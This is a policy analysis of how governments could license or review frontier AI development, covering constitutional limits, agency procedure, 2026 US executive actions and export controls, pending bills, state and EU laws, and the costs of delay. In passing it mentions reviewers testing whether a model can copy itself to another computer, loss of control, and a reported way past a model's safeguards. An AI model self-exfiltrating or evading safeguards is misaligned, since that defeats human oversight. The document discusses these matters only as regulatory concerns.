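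Only one court has directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979, a federal judge barred *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on it. The hydrogen bomb's destructive power was well known, whereas an AI catastrophe is still a forecast. Mark and Scher find no clear precedent for a prior restraint based on a speculative danger, even a danger to human existence.

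They expect courts to be more lenient about rules requiring approval for models than for research papers. A paper communicates ideas to people, but a model's *weights*, the numbers that training produces, are instructions to a machine, and people do not discuss these trillions of numbers individually. In the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged export rules that required a licence to publish his encryption program. Courts accepted that source code, which programmers read and discuss, can be speech, but they did not extend this to the machine-readable version. The appeals court later withdrew its decision, so the case is not binding precedent. On this reasoning, the algorithms that engineers write to train a model have a better claim to protection than the finished model.

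Even if a court did treat a model as speech, licensing would not necessarily be unconstitutional. Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts look for:

- clear standards for granting or refusing permission
- a prompt decision
- a right to challenge the decision in court
- a burden on the government to justify a refusal

How strictly a court examines the scheme also depends on what the reviewers test. If they check whether a model can copy itself to another computer, a court may regard the rule as neutral about what anyone says, and the government then needs only an important interest to justify it. But a rule that has them check whether the model will print instructions for a biological weapon concerns the content of text, so the government must show a compelling interest and restrict little more speech than necessary.

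Mark and Scher think a scheme could pass even this harder test. They rely on *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government forbid training terrorist groups in peaceful ways to resolve disputes, without requiring proof that an attack was imminent. The comparison seems stretched, because the ruling was about help given directly to known terrorist organisations, and a company that releases a model mostly serves ordinary customers. The comparison would be even weaker for loss of control, which need not involve terrorists, and Mark and Scher admit that some courts may find that danger too abstract.

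Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, finds it unclear whether model weights are speech, but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing scheme either way. Thorlin (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet*, sees little legal room for federal rules on models whose weights anyone can download.

For capabilities research, the government would therefore have more power over experiments than over papers. In the earlier example, researchers had a method that might halve the cost of training. Congress could probably require a permit for a large experiment, because running computers is conduct rather than speech. It would have much more trouble stopping the researchers from posting the method online afterwards. Companies often keep such methods secret for commercial reasons, so this difference matters most for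 universities and developers that publish openly.

### Why an agency could not simply write the rules

An agency also needs authority from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied to power plant emissions in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress to decide matters of great economic or political importance. Since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous law. According to Mark and Scher, no existing agency has clear power to license AI models for their capabilities.

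President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on an older law, the Defense Production Act, which is mainly a way to secure supplies for national defence. The order made some developers notify the government before training very large models and share the results of safety tests, as Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models* recounts. Nobody had challenged it in court by the time President Trump rescinded it in January 2025, but Mark and Scher think that trying to extend the Act into a licensing scheme would probably lead to a lawsuit.

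If Congress did create a regulator, ordinary procedure would make it slow. A significant new rule goes to the White House for a review of up to 90 days. The agency then takes public comments for 30 to 60 days, or as many as 180 if the rule is complex, and answers them. A second White House review can take another 90 days. These steps alone can take seven months to a year. The hypothetical company could finish its training run by the end of the shortest comment period. The agency also needs separate clearance to put standard questions to ten or more companies. Mark and Scher say this can take up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268.

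Agencies can sometimes avoid the delay. Congress can exempt an agency from these steps, and an agency can skip public comment if it has "good cause", such as an emergency. Mark and Scher cite a 2012 GAO survey in which agencies had issued about a third of their rules without advance notice. But courts read the good-cause exception narrowly, and in 2022 a judge struck down the CDC's mask requirement for public transport partly because the agency had used the exception improperly.

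Mark and Scher want Congress to grant broad exemptions, which would help a regulator keep up with AI. But Khan argues that public consultation makes it harder for companies to shape the rules in private, and that predictable rules let them plan. A sensible compromise would be for Congress to set the procedure, deadlines and right of appeal in law, and to let the agency change technical details such as compute thresholds quickly.

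### What governments could stop in late 2026

Few of the laws and proposals of late 2026 would require a developer to get permission.

| Measure | Status | Must the government agree before release? | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 (US) | In force | No, officially | Neither on paper, board-like in practice |
| Export controls on AI models (US) | Used in June 2026 | No, but they can cut off access later | Neither |
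| MONITOR Act (US) | Bill | Yes | Board-like |
| FRONTIER Act (US) | Bill | No, but it could block dangerous models | Mostly assessment-like |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | No, but it could block models and limit how fast capabilities grow | Mixed |
| SB 53 (California) and RAISE Act (New York) | In force, and from January 2027 | No | Assessment-like |
| AI Act's rules on systemic risk (EU) | In force | No, but it can restrict a model later | Assessment-like |

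The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order President Trump signed on 2 June, tells officials to design a "voluntary framework" under which developers give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, using a classified test of their hacking abilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify. The order states that nothing in the section on this framework authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

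Ten days later, on 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 from all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company disabled both models for every customer in order to comply. The government's letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed that someone had shown officials a way to get past some of Fable's safeguards, and it argued that applying the same standard to all developers would essentially stop all new frontier releases.

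The government did not publish the letter or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* considers the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 the most likely basis. The Commerce Department can use this law to tell a company privately that it needs a licence for a particular export, and has often done so for sales of chips to China. Letting a foreigner in the United States use controlled technology can also count as an export, so an export rule could shut down a service within the country. Just Security calls the breadth of the order unprecedented.

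Another Just Security article argues that courts would quickly stop any AI permitting process that had no plausible basis in a statute. Export control law provides such a basis, at least for restricting foreigners' access. The 2018 law also exempts the department from the usual public comment requirements and most ordinary court review, so the department avoids the delays that would hold up a new AI agency. But the June order did not prohibit Anthropic from training models or its American employees from using the two it had.

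Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports that the department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic worked with it on a national security review. By then the government had also asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. OpenAI agreed, but said it did not think this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE (2026). In July the administration reportedly cleared GPT-5.6 for wide release.

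Conner (2026), in the article *The Many Open Questions* for the legal site Lawfare, calls the result a de facto licensing system. Conner makes the full argument in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which says that the order, the export controls and the limits on GPT-5.6 would not amount to licensing individually, but together let the government decide when a model comes out and who gets it first. The centre is a left-leaning think tank and a critic of the president, but the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reached much the same conclusion.

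The description seems right, since a company that has watched a rival lose its best products has good reason to accept a voluntary request. But this licensing system does poorly on the safeguards that Mark and Scher list. Its standards are secret, since the administration did not publish the framework it finished in August. Its decisions have been fairly quick, but a company has no obvious place to appeal. On the day of the June order, Anthropic had received only verbal evidence from the government. Conner warns that a president could use such a system to favour one company, or to give one political party early access to a model.

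### The bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 4 December 2026) compares three proposals that would put the government's role into law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act is the only one of these bills that would require approval before every release of an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and would set no binding federal safety standards. The regulator could act against a model, but a developer that heard nothing from the regulator could presumably release it.

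The SAFE AI Act would affect capabilities research most directly. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies, where they could see an internal model that is helping to design its successor. A board that only approves releases might never see such a model. The government could also require limits on how fast capabilities grow, and developers would be liable if their models harmed outsiders through actions nobody intended. However, most of the draft's measures would not start for 18 months, and the models they were meant to cover would probably be out of date by then.

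None of the three is law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September 2026 that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor. That month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), Public Citizen and other organisations asked the Senate for binding standards set by the government and mandatory independent audits.

Anthropic's position is less clear. In its June statement, it wrote that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set out in law. In October, *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make a dangerous release even harder to prevent.

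### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and to report on each new model by the time they release it. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties but sets a 72-hour deadline for most incidents. The New York legislature originally voted to forbid the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but later amendments removed the ban.

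Under SB 53, a developer can be fined for breaking its own published framework. A company whose framework promises to halt training after a bad test result could therefore be fined for continuing. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 1 percent of what a training run at New York's compute threshold would have cost in 2023. A company can also rewrite its framework, as long as it publishes and explains the change.

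Under the EU's AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must test it, assess and reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The developer doesn't need permission to train or sell the model, but the European Commission can demand access to evaluate it and, if necessary, restrict it, withdraw it from the market or recall it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

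This resembles environmental review with a stronger regulator. The developer writes the assessment and makes the first decision, and officials can overrule the developer later. This works if a model's dangers appear gradually while the developer sells access through its own service, but it works badly if the model's weights are already on thousands of computers or if the model causes harm inside a laboratory outside Europe.

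### Asking a court to stop development

Some opponents of frontier AI have gone to court rather than wait for a review law. On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (November 2026), the nonprofits want the court to block further development of the most advanced models. They rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

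The lawsuit differs from a review board or an impact assessment because no reviewer would examine individual projects. Its advantage is that California's unfair competition law already applies to private companies and lets judges order them to stop a practice. The men who sued over the Large Hadron Collider failed partly because the injury they feared was speculative. Under the California law, a private plaintiff must have lost money or property. In 2023 the state's supreme court held that an organisation can meet this requirement by diverting staff time to fight the practice, so the nonprofits could plausibly qualify to sue.

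Winning would be much harder. A judge would have to decide that building a more capable model is unfair to the public, although no legislature has forbidden it and several have chosen to require disclosure instead. The companies could also argue that an order against development is a prior restraint. If the nonprofits won, the judge would still have to define which models were too advanced, decide what evidence could justify resuming work, and find someone to check that the companies had stopped.

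## Delay, competition and regulatory capture

Even if a country solved the legal problems and gave good reviewers the power to stop a training run, a review board could still make AI more dangerous by holding back careful developers while reckless ones carried on. It could also make AI safer without refusing any project, by slowing everyone down. Much depends on how long a review takes and what people do during the delay.

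### How many models appear during one review

Anthropic and OpenAI released 14 flagship models in the first 265 days of 2026, or one every 19 days, according to 新智元's *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026). A new release isn't always much more capable than the last, and other measures give longer intervals. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that since February 2024, the leading model on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests, has typically kept its place for about seven weeks. Anthropic's Opus models came out in May, July and September 2026, about two months apart. The investor Tomasz Tunguz, who uses a different index, found a median of about 3.5 months between large improvements.

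The table shows how many of these steps would fit into each of three review periods. The US government now gets up to 30 days with certain models before release. The longest period, 2.2 years, is the median for environmental impact statements completed in 2024, according to the Council on Environmental Quality's *Environmental Impact Statement Timelines (2010-2024)* (2025).

| What counts as a step | Typical interval | 30 days | One year | 2.2 years |
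|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any Anthropic or OpenAI flagship | 19 days | 1.6 | 19 | 42 |
| A new leader on the index | 7 weeks | 0.6 | 7 | 16 |
| A new version of Opus | 2 months | 0.5 | 6 | 13 |
| A large improvement | 3.5 months | 0.3 | 3 | 8 |

The slowest count, that of big improvements, is the most relevant to safety, because a cheaper model or a narrow lead on an index may create no new danger. A 30-day review would usually end before the next big improvement, but a one-year review would span three. Epoch AI has found that frontier models' scores on its index rise by 14 points a year. About 8 points separate GPT-5 from GPT-5.5, so a leading model would be well out of date by the end of a one-year review.

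A long review reduces the number of models a company can train mainly if the company can't use each model until its review ends. Otherwise, it can train the next model while reviewers examine the last. Suppose a company takes four months to train each model and needs each one to help build the next. In five years it could train 15 models without review, 12 if it had to wait a month before using each one, and fewer than four if it had to wait a year. If the review delayed only the public release, the company would still train all 15, but with a one-year wait its staff would be using a model three generations ahead of the one the public had.

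AI developers increasingly rely on one model to build the next. 新智元 cites an Anthropic report in which the share of AI research and development Claude could lead on its own rose from less than 1 percent in February 2026 to 26 percent in August.

Waiting is also expensive for developers because customers move to new models quickly. *Teams are moving to new models* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks among customers of the web hosting company Vercel. A developer that waited a month while its rivals kept releasing models could miss much of the period when customers wanted its model. It would lose far less if its rivals had to wait too. The government has already shortened its review of new models once. According to *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, an earlier draft of the June order allowed 90 days, but the president chose not to sign that draft.

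### The case for slowing everything down

Some people who fear that AI will cause human extinction think delay is the best thing regulation could offer, and a few have proposed deliberately burdensome rules. They want more time because they doubt that researchers will learn to control highly capable AI before somebody builds it. They also think regulators often fail to protect the public but reliably impede production. On this view, the vague wording and pointless forms that are faults in most industries would be advantages in AI, because a developer filling in forms about its effect on jobs has less time to build the next model. A bill that included every interest group's demands would also attract more votes.

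Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022) mentions the idea of campaigning for regulation because one expects the rules to "hamstring the industry". It cites European restrictions on genetically modified crops and American restrictions on nuclear power as examples of rules that have stopped an industry.

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts makes the more moderate argument that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution, and that economic pressure to develop them is weaker than people assume. For example, Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould affected bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939. Grace also thinks people wrongly dismiss a delay because it can't last forever.

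Grace's examples show that slowing a technology is possible, but deliberately bad regulation is a poor way to do it. Reviewers often approve the proposals they receive. Stanford's panel eventually supported all 41 projects it reviewed, and a commercial review board approved a surgical gel that didn't exist. A rich developer could hire people to get through a confusing process that usually ended in approval. Vague rules would also be the easiest to challenge in American courts, which look for clear standards and prompt decisions when a licence restricts speech.

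Bad rules may not last. Frustration with delays helped persuade both parties in Congress to weaken NEPA, and an AI law that caused similar frustration could be repealed before the most dangerous models arrived. Its supporters would also have misled legislators about its purpose, which would make it harder to pass a better law.

A temporary halt could also make the next advance in AI larger. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. If governments stopped large training runs for a year while chip sales kept growing, the first new model afterwards could be a much bigger advance than usual, and people would have had fewer intermediate models to learn from. The halt would probably reduce chip sales, but developers could still apply a year's worth of better methods all at once.

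### What people could do with the time

A delay is most useful when people can learn something or improve their defences before it ends. In 1960, a company applied to sell the sedative thalidomide in the United States. Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the FDA, delayed the decision by repeatedly asking for more evidence of its safety. In late 1961, doctors abroad linked the drug to severe birth defects, and its German manufacturer withdrew it. The drug affected more than 10,000 children worldwide, but very few in the United States.

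Kelsey's delay worked partly because people in other countries were already taking thalidomide. If every country had waited, the evidence of harm would have had to come from better tests. A worldwide halt to frontier AI would have the same drawback, so governments would need to fund safety research during the halt rather than just wait for accidents to reveal the dangers.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent example of using a delay well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that selected partners used the model to find and fix software flaws before its public release. In June 2026, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious flaws, more than three and a half times the monthly record before Mythos. The model's share of these is uncertain, but giving defenders a head start has a clear advantage. A month in which only the reviewers had access would have been much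 less useful.

### When caution costs lives

Delay can also kill people. Grace's list of technologies held back by caution includes vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes throat infections and rheumatic heart disease. American regulators banned human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, although strep A killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. They had reason for concern, because some vaccinated children in an earlier trial had developed rheumatic fever. Nobody can say how many deaths the ban caused, because nobody knows whether the trials would have produced a vaccine that worked.

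Drug regulation provides broader evidence. After thalidomide, Congress required companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs introduced each year then fell by more than half, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that new drugs also became scarcer in other countries, so the law may not explain the whole fall. Still, a regulator gets more blame for approving a dangerous drug than for delaying a good one, because the people harmed by the delay are hard to identify.

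People who want to slow AI often accept all this but think the comparison changes if the technology could kill everyone. Suppose a year's delay would cause one million deaths by postponing new medicines that AI would have produced. With about 8.3 billion people alive, the delay would prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than about one in 8,300. If the delay caused ten million deaths, it would have to lower the chance by more than about one in 830.

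This calculation is a strong reply to anyone who thinks the medical cases settle the matter, but it assumes that delay makes extinction less likely. If the delay let a more reckless developer take the lead and raised the risk by one in 8,300, the million lives would be lost and everyone would also be less safe. It is therefore important to estimate how a particular scheme would affect the risk, which can't be inferred from the size of the possible disaster.

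### Safety researchers and careful developers

A board that reviewed all work on large models would also delay research on making them safer. Exempting safety research would require someone to define it. A court might read the exemption narrowly, and developers would have good reason to describe capabilities research as safety research. Review would have little effect on small groups that work on theory, because they don't train large models, but it would be a bigger obstacle for groups that need to experiment on frontier models.

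The cost of applying would also burden small groups most. If an application took $200,000 of staff time, it would add 0.2 percent to the cost of a $100 million training run but 40 percent to the cost of a $500,000 safety project. Europe's general privacy law had a similar effect when it came into force in 2018. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) found that websites quickly cut the number of outside technology vendors they used by 15 percent and tended to keep the large ones. Most of the effect disappeared by the end of the year, although it lasted longer in advertising. An AI scheme could reduce the problem by basing fees on computing power and giving small projects free help applying.

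Regulators could also lead developers to keep using outdated safety methods. If a board had approved one way of monitoring a model, a developer might keep using it rather than risk another review by switching to a better one. A scheme could let developers add safeguards without approval and require approval only to remove them.

Grace describes a related worry that pressure to slow down will mostly affect the friendliest and most careful companies, so that reckless ones get ahead. This is a serious objection to voluntary schemes. Depending on whom it covers, a binding rule could have the opposite effect, since a careful developer would already have done much of the testing and a careless one would have to catch up.

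Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported that the current American framework applies only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which probably means models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. American companies that publish their models' weights are exempt, although they can't withdraw a model once people have downloaded it. Chinese models are also outside the framework. One of them, GLM-5.3, was the best open model for hacking in October 2026, and Epoch AI estimated that it was only six or seven months behind the best closed models. The review can therefore give defenders some extra time, but it can't keep attackers from getting those abilities for long.

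### Would the work move abroad?

Rules in one country could also send AI research elsewhere. RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that American limits on releasing and exporting models could slow innovation at home and help Chinese companies win foreign customers. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. If Chinese developers kept up their pace, a review that delayed American development by a month would cut the average lead by about a seventh, and a one-year delay would eliminate it.

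Review delays in the United States might not help Chinese developers catch up. Developers who are behind learn from the leaders' products and papers, so a slower American industry would probably slow its competitors somewhat. China also requires ethics reviews, which can take about two months for some projects. A delay that affected only public releases would cost American companies sales without stopping their research.

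In other fields, strict rules have moved some research abroad but not all of it. In 2001, President George W. Bush limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells to cell lines that already existed. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern (2012) estimated that American output fell 35 to 40 percent below what they would have expected without the limit. Most of the shortfall came in the first two years. Output recovered partly because American scientists worked with foreign partners, and researchers at the richest universities produced much of the research. Because the policy limited only funding, its effects may understate those of a ban.

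The examples in Astral Codex Ten Podcast are less encouraging for people who want to stop a technology everywhere. The EU approved very few genetically modified crops for farming, but farmers in the Americas planted them widely. In 2012 the German company BASF moved the headquarters of its plant biotechnology business to North Carolina, citing a lack of acceptance in Europe. American utilities didn't start building any new nuclear reactors for more than 30 years after 1978, for both economic and regulatory reasons, while France kept building them into the 1990s.

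Human cloning and genetic engineering are more encouraging precedents for AI's critics. Grace notes that hardly anyone pursues them, even without a formal international agreement, and that China imprisoned a scientist who had edited the genes of babies. But nearly everyone disapproved of what he did, and no large industry depended on it. Frontier AI already has customers and military uses, so governments would be under much more pressure to let it continue.

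Governments copy one another's rules. The EU adopted its privacy law in 2016, California passed a similar one in 2018 and China followed in 2021. New York has rewritten parts of its AI law to match California's. But five years is a long time in AI, and the US still has no general federal privacy law. A country that acted first could not count on others to follow before it lost its lead. An agreement to start at the same time would be much safer, if governments could check that everyone complied.

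### When companies capture the regulator

*Regulatory capture* happens when a regulator comes to serve the companies it is supposed to control. The companies may supply most of its information and hire its former staff. Established companies can also benefit from strict rules that keep out new competitors.

*Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, August 2026) describes a plan for a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis had proposed it, and other AI leaders had endorsed it. Their support is useful because they know the technology and could cooperate with the testers. It is also a reason to keep them from choosing the tests or the testers, since they could write standards that their own models already meet.

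Some people who want to slow AI don't mind capture, because they think that if only a few developers were left, they could more easily agree to slow down, and outsiders would have fewer companies to persuade. This is possible, but American airlines kept competing when regulation protected them from new rivals. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could fly between states, received 79 applications to start major airlines between 1950 and 1974 and approved none. It also controlled fares, so the existing airlines competed by adding flights and buying faster planes. Protected AI companies might likewise keep competing to build the most capable model.

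Only a few companies lead frontier AI development, and the leader has changed 17 times since February 2024. Siegler wrote in August 2026 that the frontier seemed "sort of paused", though there was no formal agreement to stop. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. An agreement may be easier to negotiate among so few companies, but someone still has to negotiate and enforce it. Companies that agreed to delay products could also be accused of breaking antitrust law unless the government permitted it.

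Politicians can misuse a regulator too. *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model's release* (Stan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 the government wanted to approve GPT-5.6's early customers one by one. That would let officials favour some customers over others. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* mentions a suspicion that the order against Anthropic that month had more to do with the administration's feud with the company than with the danger of its models. Nobody has proved this, but a secret process makes it hard to rule out. Published reasons and an appeal to an independent court would help against both kinds of misuse.

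### Filtering, improving and slowing

Much of the disagreement about AI review comes from treating three aims as one. Reviewers could filter out dangerous projects, improve the projects they approve, or slow all projects down, and each aim needs a differently designed review process.

| Aim | Projects to review | Best timing | Power needed | Sign of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out dangerous projects | The few that could do great harm | As fast as good evidence allows | Refusal | Dangerous projects stop and harmless ones go ahead |
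| Improve projects | Any that could benefit from advice | Early, while plans are easy to change | Enough to make developers respond | Developers change their plans |
| Slow all projects | Everything that makes AI more capable | A long delay that developers can't avoid | A limit that applies to everyone | AI advances more slowly |

The Stanford panel mainly aimed to improve projects, so its record of 41 approvals is less worrying than it would be for a board meant to filter out dangerous training runs. Giving the panel more power to refuse projects might have made its advice less useful, because researchers who feared a refusal would have been less open about the risks.

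Using review to filter out dangerous AI projects conflicts with using it to slow development generally. If reviewers could reliably recognise a dangerous model in one day, review would work well as a filter but cause little delay. A scheme meant to slow everything would also send harmless experiments to the reviewers who are supposed to find the dangerous ones. In the earlier example, they would have to find 100 dangerous experiments among 9,900 harmless ones.

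A government that wanted a general slowdown could cap the computing power used for training, as Miotti proposed, and legislators could openly debate how much progress to give up. A board could then quickly examine the largest permitted runs. Advisers with no power to block a run could talk to developers months earlier, before they reserved a data centre.
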